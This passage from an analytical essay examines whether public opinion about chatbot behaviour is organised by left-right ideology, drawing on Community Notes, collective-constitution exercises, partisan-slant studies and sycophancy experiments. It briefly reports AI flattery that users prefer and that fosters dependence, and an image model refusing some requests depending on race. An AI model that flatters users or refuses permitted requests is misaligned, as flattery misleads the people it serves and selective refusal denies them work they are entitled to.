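X also withholds a note when the two sides can't agree on it, an approach that a chatbot can't easily copy. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 12 percent of the notes that called a post misleading reached the public, raters rejected 3 percent, and the other 85 percent remained undecided. Agreement was rarer on divisive subjects. Around the 2024 US presidential election, 7 percent of notes about the election reached the public, compared with 15 percent of all notes in the same period. An AI asked about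 the election must give some response, and users may dispute even a refusal.

### Rewards for agreeing with the other side

Contributors on X also face some outside pressure. They earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual verdict. The original algorithm also discarded ratings from people who matched its provisional verdicts less than 66 percent of the time. This and a similar test for authors removed about half of the raters. Unlike party discipline, these rewards discourage people from siding with their own camp, because the verdict depends on agreement between the two sides.

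Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, examined whether such incentives change how people rate. They compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch to the bridging algorithm, which the site announced in a banner. After the switch, the positions of both raters and notes fell less sharply into two groups. People disagreed more often, with the share of negative interactions rising from 32 to 39 percent, but less of the disagreement followed a single divide, and a measure of how cleanly contributors split into two opposing sides dropped from 0.74 to 0.65.

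Much the same happened among contributors who were active in both periods, so new arrivals don't fully explain it. Changes in the news might explain it. The switch came on February 28, 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and notes about that war are among those that divide raters along both dimensions. Bertani and colleagues did not compare topics, and they say their study can't establish a cause.

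If the algorithm was responsible, the dimensionality of ratings depends partly on how a platform uses them. A company that told its raters it would reward AI answers with broad appeal might get ratings that look less polarized than the raters' opinions are.

### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the American public to choose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise. The organizers recruited 1,002 adults to match the country in age, gender, income and region, and admitted only people with some familiarity with generative AI. On Polis, an online platform, participants voted to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and could add their own.

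Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. The researchers then selected statements by "group-aware consensus", a score that Polis calculates by sorting participants into opinion groups, estimating the share of each group that agrees with a statement, and multiplying the shares together. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers chose that cutoff to get the same number of distinct ideas as in Anthropic's own list of principles, or "constitution".

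Polis found two groups, but they agreed on most statements. The median statement had a consensus score of 0.70. Another measure, 1 minus the gap between the share who agree and the share who disagree, had a median of 0.25. A statement scores 0.25 on this measure if, for example, 80 percent agree, 5 percent disagree and 15 percent pass.

According to Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the groups agreed, for example, that a chatbot should provide balanced information reflecting all sides and should adapt to people with disabilities. Almost no one wanted it to be an ordained minister. The groups disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and whether it should put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. That sounds like a familiar political divide, though two statements are little evidence.

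We can't tell from the Polis map whether this was the only divide. Polis uses principal components analysis, which finds the direction along which participants' votes differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation. Polis stops at two so that it can draw the result on a flat screen. If people disagreed equally about twenty unrelated questions, the two directions would capture only about a tenth of the variation, but Polis would still draw the map. It then forms groups using k-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest of several central points and will divide even a single round cloud of points with no gaps.

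Huang and colleagues published the votes, so a researcher could hide some of them and test how many dimensions best predict the hidden ones, as Marble and Tyler did with survey answers. The test might not reveal much, because participants averaged 34 votes each, about one for every eight statements. Also, on the median statement, guessing that everyone gives the more popular answer would be right at least 75 percent of the time. That would leave few errors for a model to explain, just as unanimous votes provide no information for roll-call scaling.

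Some of the agreement probably comes from asking about principles one at a time. Almost anyone will agree that an AI should be honest and that it should be kind. They may disagree about which matters more when someone asks the AI to judge a bad poem, and the exercise didn't ask them to choose. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the trade-offs between principles to the model.

### OpenAI asks people to rank responses

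OpenAI's public consultation used actual responses. The company publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. After pilot studies with about 1,000 people, OpenAI ran a study of similar size that compared public opinion with the Spec.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might differ. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI had generated three of the four responses to represent different opinions about the best answer.

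OpenAI then had its own model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In response, the company adopted some changes to the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI has since described collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in.

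These are gaps between the public and a document, not disagreements within the public. If every participant had wanted franker criticism of conspiracy theories than the Spec allowed, the gap would have been large even though the participants agreed with one another. The 80 percent figure is also weak evidence about disagreement among participants. If it refers to choices between pairs of responses, two people who each match the model 80 percent of the time could agree on 60 to 100 percent of the pairs. If their departures from the Spec were unrelated, they would agree on 68 percent (0.8² + 0.2²). OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research.

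The company also released the data. Where the four responses to a prompt have a natural order, such as from most to least cautious, a researcher could use the full rankings to count how many people's preferences are single-peaked, which a record of favorites can't show. For any given order, 8 of the 24 possible rankings are single-peaked, so people who ranked at random would produce one a third of the time. A median rule would need a rate far above that for each kind of prompt, since people might have single-peaked preferences about political answers but not about sexual content.

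## Surveys and experiments on ideology in opinion about AI behavior

Americans of both parties largely agree that AI answers to political questions tend to lean left, and both rate answers without a slant highest. There is much less evidence that people's preferences about behavior such as flattery and helpfulness follow ideology. That could change, because politicians have begun to take positions on how AI should behave.

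### The case for ideology

People who have never thought about how a chatbot should behave still have opinions about prejudice, free speech, authority and personal responsibility, and they can apply those opinions to its responses. Someone who thinks universities protect students too much from offense may dislike an AI that adds warnings, and someone who worries about prejudice may want the AI to object when a user repeats a stereotype. If one outlook guides many such judgments, they will fall along a single dimension even without whips or party leaders, as Community Notes ratings largely do.

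Ideology could also matter more to a developer than its power to predict individual choices suggests. If raters' personal tastes cancel out across thousands of ratings, a small, consistent difference between liberals and conservatives would remain and could determine how the AI behaves.

A median on the left-right line works only if people roughly agree on how responses are ordered from left to right and prefer responses near their own position. If the developer also wants to use that line to settle refusals, warmth and moral advice, people who want similar political answers must also want similar behavior in those areas.

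### How readers judged answers to thirty political questions

The best evidence on the order of responses comes from the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions, on subjects including transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 language models from eight companies (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each. They compared the models head to head without knowing which model had written each answer.

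On 18 of the 30 questions, Democrats and Republicans both saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats in seven companies' models, though Republicans thought the slant was larger. Readers rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with about four times the slant of Google's. They rated the models from Elon Musk's xAI second, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased answers.

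One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that it should, because execution gives people no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or whether the penalty deters crime, and readers judged it left-leaning.

The researchers then instructed models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides" more often. Readers perceived less left-leaning slant, with the largest change among Republicans. Readers also rated the neutral answers higher in quality and said they were more likely to consider using the models that wrote them.

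Readers from both parties saw most of these answers on the same side of neutral, which suggests that people roughly agree on how to order responses, at least on political questions. However, the study could not have revealed a second dimension, because it asked readers about partisan slant. Two answers can lean equally far left even if one is preachy and the other is friendly and brief.

The slant people see also depends on how long a model's answer can be. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* criticizes a different study for making AIs answer political questions in 30 words or fewer. The essay reports that ChatGPT usually presented both sides when asked similar questions under realistic conditions. A length limit is therefore a form of agenda control, since it can rule out balanced answers.

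### Preferring neutrality but disagreeing about where it lies

People who agree that an answer leans left may still disagree about whether it should. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a second round of the study, which covered major models released by late summer 2025. Republicans rated the quality of Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats likewise rated Democratic-slanted answers more highly. But all three groups rated answers without a slant much higher than slanted ones.

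If answers are placed on a line from left-slanted through unslanted to right-slanted, a group that likes the unslanted answer best has single-peaked preferences, however it ranks the two ends. The median on these questions would then be an unslanted answer, almost regardless of how many Democrats or Republicans a developer recruited. The median rule suits this case unusually well, though there is little conflict to settle.

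These are group averages, so many individuals may still prefer partisan answers. If readers themselves decided which answers were slanted, some may have called an answer neutral because they agreed with it.

The parties also disagree about which answers are neutral. In the second round, Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in all five major models, and Democrats saw such a slant in only three. An answer that seems balanced to a typical Democrat may seem slightly left-leaning to a typical Republican. Ideology still divides their preferences about AI answers, but probably less than it divides their opinions on the death penalty itself.

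These results also don't show how people want an AI to handle contested facts, because the researchers chose questions on which people mostly disagree about values. A preference for balance on school vouchers, for example, is weak evidence of what users want when someone asks whether vaccines cause autism. Hall told Harrison that the team planned to test questions with clear factual answers, and that readers might perceive even a plain statement of the facts as biased. People don't want neutrality on everything, either. In February 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeted memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that each person must decide. Google quickly fixed the problem.

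### Comparing ideology with age, gender and country

To see how much ideology matters, we need to compare it with other differences between raters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge AI responses to gender-related prompts. Each person rated five responses on five qualities.

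The study was well suited to revealing ideological differences. The prompts included insulting questions about women, and the researchers told a model without safety filtering to write some responses as a Republican voter would, some as a believer in patriarchy, and others with a focus on equality or empathy.

The table shows odds ratios from a model that includes all the characteristics together. A number above 1 means the first group named was more likely to give a high rating, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

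| Quality | Conservative vs. liberal | Male vs. female | Aged 51–60 vs. 18–30 | Black vs. white | Germany vs. US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.94 | 0.82* | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| Stereotypical bias | 1.04 | 0.79* | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Emotional awareness | 1.27* | 1.01 | 0.90 | 1.44* | 1.08 |
| Sensitivity and openness | 1.28* | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.58* | 0.98 |
| Helpfulness | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.59* | 1.11 | 0.86 |

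Ideology made a reliable difference on two of the five qualities, and on both the difference between Black and white raters was larger. Gender mattered for toxicity and bias, but ideology did not. Country made no reliable difference to any rating. Age had the largest effect on helpfulness ratings, but raters over 60 did not differ reliably from the youngest group, so the effect doesn't look like a steady trend.

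Even the statistically significant effects of ideology are small. If a liberal had a 50 percent chance of agreeing that a response was emotionally aware, an odds ratio of 1.27 would mean an otherwise similar conservative had a 56 percent chance. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, that gap of 6 percentage points would account for about 0.4 percent of the variation in whether people agree.

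Most of the disagreement about toxicity was between raters with the same ideology. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Some of the remaining disagreement is surely carelessness or uncertainty, but we can't tell how much because nobody rated the same response twice.

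Ali and colleagues also trained models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored about 5 percentage points higher on that quality than models trained on conservatives' ratings, but the two sets of models did not differ reliably in toxicity. If one ideological dimension shaped ratings of both qualities, we might have expected training on one to affect the other.

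Only 19 percent of the study's participants called themselves conservative or rather conservative, and the comparison leaves out religion and experience with AI. An unfiltered model rarely refuses, so we can learn little from the ratings about how liberals and conservatives judge refusals.

There is some indirect evidence about religion. *DVMap* (2026) analyzed the World Values Survey and found that religion, income and occupation predicted answers in some areas of values much better than country did. Those answers were about people's values in general and may not carry over to what people want from a chatbot.

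### Flattery and truthfulness

Experiments on flattery are closer to everyday use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people held short conversations with three AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent picked the flattering one, compared with about a third expected by chance. The topics people had chosen to discuss made no reliable difference.

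If the three AIs lie on a line from challenging to flattering, the median favorite is the flattering one. This result is stable, because an option that most people rank first wins every majority comparison and can't be part of a cycle. Few developers would be happy with this result, though. People who picked the flattering AI tended to say they did so because it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

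Political differences may play little part in people's preference for flattering AI. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that gender, agreeableness and use of AI were related to how people responded to an AI, but that none of the traits tested reliably changed the effect of flattery. Such tests can miss small differences, and this result does not establish that liberals and conservatives like flattery equally.

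The same experiments gave weak evidence that people do not judge flattery and warmth separately. The effect of flattery on people's willingness to return depended on how humanlike the AI's style was, though this result was barely statistically significant. This would be a problem for issue-by-issue medians if the same person wants more flattery from a humanlike AI than from a machinelike one.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 49 percent of respondents asked for truthfulness, the most common request, while 22 percent asked for politeness and 18 percent objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence opinions. These figures count only what people mentioned, so the other 51 percent may want truthfulness too. Respondents disagreed about whether an AI should behave like a human, with some requesting this and 5 percent rejecting it.

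*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cautions that people's stated wishes may not match what they prefer when they use an AI. A person who asks for honesty but then chooses flattering responses has no single ideal point that a median rule could use. The developer has to decide which preference to follow, and that decision could affect the outcome more than any difference between the parties.

### When moral advice reverses direction

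Moral advice is a more promising place to look for ideology. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a part of OpenAI's public consultation in which participants rated criteria for judging AI responses. They scored each criterion from −10, meaning that the AI should avoid it, to 10, and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

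Many of the criteria conflict. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Its positively rated criteria include both stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, nonjudgmental tone. Another prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Its positively rated criteria include both leaving out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it and explaining the relevant Islamic context.

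Ideology could organize such judgments without ranking people by how much moral comment they want. A liberal might want the AI to condemn the manager's plan but describe polygyny neutrally, while a conservative might want the reverse. Their ideology would perfectly predict their answers to both prompts, yet they would have the same score for how much moral comment they want on average. A moderate level of moral comment on every prompt would satisfy neither of them.

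Hitzig and colleagues also tested how well the criteria predicted people's choices between new responses. They combined participants' ratings into one score per response. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 percent of the time, while the scores matched the group's overall ranking on about three quarters of the pairs. The rate for individuals was similar among people who had helped write the criteria and new participants from 31 countries.

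A shared score therefore leaves nearly 40 percent of individual choices unexplained. Noise and private taste could also produce this remainder, so it does not measure ideological conflict. Many choices were also probably close to ties, because the new responses were either rewrites of one popular original or the original itself.

### Political prompts among everyday ones

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 Americans in late September, 21 percent said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10 percent said the same about deciding whom to vote for.

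Political questions may be a small part of what people ask. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. This figure measures biased answers, not political questions, and comes from the company's own evaluation method. Hall warns that AI judgments of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans, so users might see bias more often. Even if they saw it a hundred times as often, they would see it in less than 1 percent of responses.

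Developers should therefore be careful about applying the slant study's results to a whole AI system. The study, which used 30 questions, is good evidence of how people judge answers on divisive political subjects. The flattery experiment, in which people chose their own topics, is probably a better guide to most conversations.

### A gap on every question

Surveys often report that Democrats and Republicans answer a question differently. Even a long list of such gaps does not show that opinion runs along a left-right line.

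Suppose 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives answer 20 questions about an AI's behavior, such as whether it should add a warning or soften its criticism. On every question, 55 percent of the liberals and 45 percent of the conservatives choose the same option. In a sample this large, each of these 10-point gaps would be hard to dismiss as chance. But someone who guessed people's answers from their ideology would be right only 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

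The gaps also don't show how many dimensions there are. The table describes three groups of people who would produce exactly the same gaps.

| How a person's 20 answers fit together | Gap on each question | Answers that ideology predicts | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, except through ideology | 10 points | 55% | One, very weak |
| Same side on all five questions within each of four topics, but topics otherwise unrelated | 10 points | 55% | Four, strong |
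| Same side on all 20 questions | 10 points | 55% | One, very strong |

In the group whose answers are unrelated, one of a person's answers predicts another only 50.5 percent of the time. In the group where each member takes the same side on every question, one answer predicts all the others. But 45 percent of the liberals in that second group are at the conservative end, so the dimension isn't ideology even there.

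A researcher needs many answers from each person to distinguish these groups, as Marble and Tyler had in their study of political opinion. Separate polls about refusals, flattery and warmth could all show a partisan gap without showing the number of dimensions.

### How AI behavior could become a party issue

The low constraint among opinions about AI today may not last. If most people learn from others which opinions belong together, as Converse thought, politicians could teach the public a package of opinions about AI.

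President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), is an early example of how such a package might form. Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

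The order covers only federal purchases, so it does not regulate how a company's public chatbot answers. It lets companies meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the instructions they give a model. If the order affects raters, it will probably do so by suggesting which kinds of AI behavior belong together.

Trump's order gives three examples of AI behavior. One AI changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it accepted the same request for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order attributes all three to ideology, though a historical inaccuracy, a refusal and a moral judgment are quite different behaviors. People who accept that account may start to see an unrelated refusal as political,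 and those who distrust Trump may start to defend that refusal.

The package can have a noticeable effect even if only some people learn it. Among the 2,000 people whose answers were related only through ideology, if a fifth of each camp adopts its party's side on all 20 questions, the gap on each question grows from 10 points to 28, and one answer then predicts another about 60 percent of the time. People who follow politics closely would probably change first, since they already have the most constrained opinions.

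However, the parties may not take opposite sides. The order's general principles resemble what readers of both parties liked in the slant study. Democratic and Republican politicians could both promise neutral AI and argue about who would deliver it. Voters would then not have two clearly opposed sets of positions to choose between.

The 2026 midterm campaign also gave voters few cues about how an AI should answer them, at least in the main disputes that *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes. Data centers were prominent in major races, and Trump opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. A voter could learn a party's position on data centers and still not know whether the party thinks a chatbot should soften its criticism of a poem.

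AP-NORC found that before the election, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. People who trust neither party on AI may be slower to adopt either party's opinions about how AI should behave.

### Opinion about AI in general

General opinions about AI are a poor substitute for opinions about its behavior, but they help show whether the whole subject has already become partisan. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast. The 22-point gap is substantial, but knowing a person's party would not help anyone guess their answer, because most people in both parties said "too fast." With equal numbers from each party, guessing that answer for everyone would be right 65 percent of the time.

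Most Republicans also gave this answer, even though President Trump opposed slowing AI down. A single poll can't show whether he had persuaded some Republicans, but the party was clearly not united behind his position.

Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but the parties differed more on limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. The environment was a partisan issue long before chatbots existed, so people may have applied opinions they already held. If opinion about AI behavior develops in the same way, ideological differences should appear first over responses that touch on old political disputes, such as answers about climate policy, and much later, if at all, over how warmly the AI greets its user.
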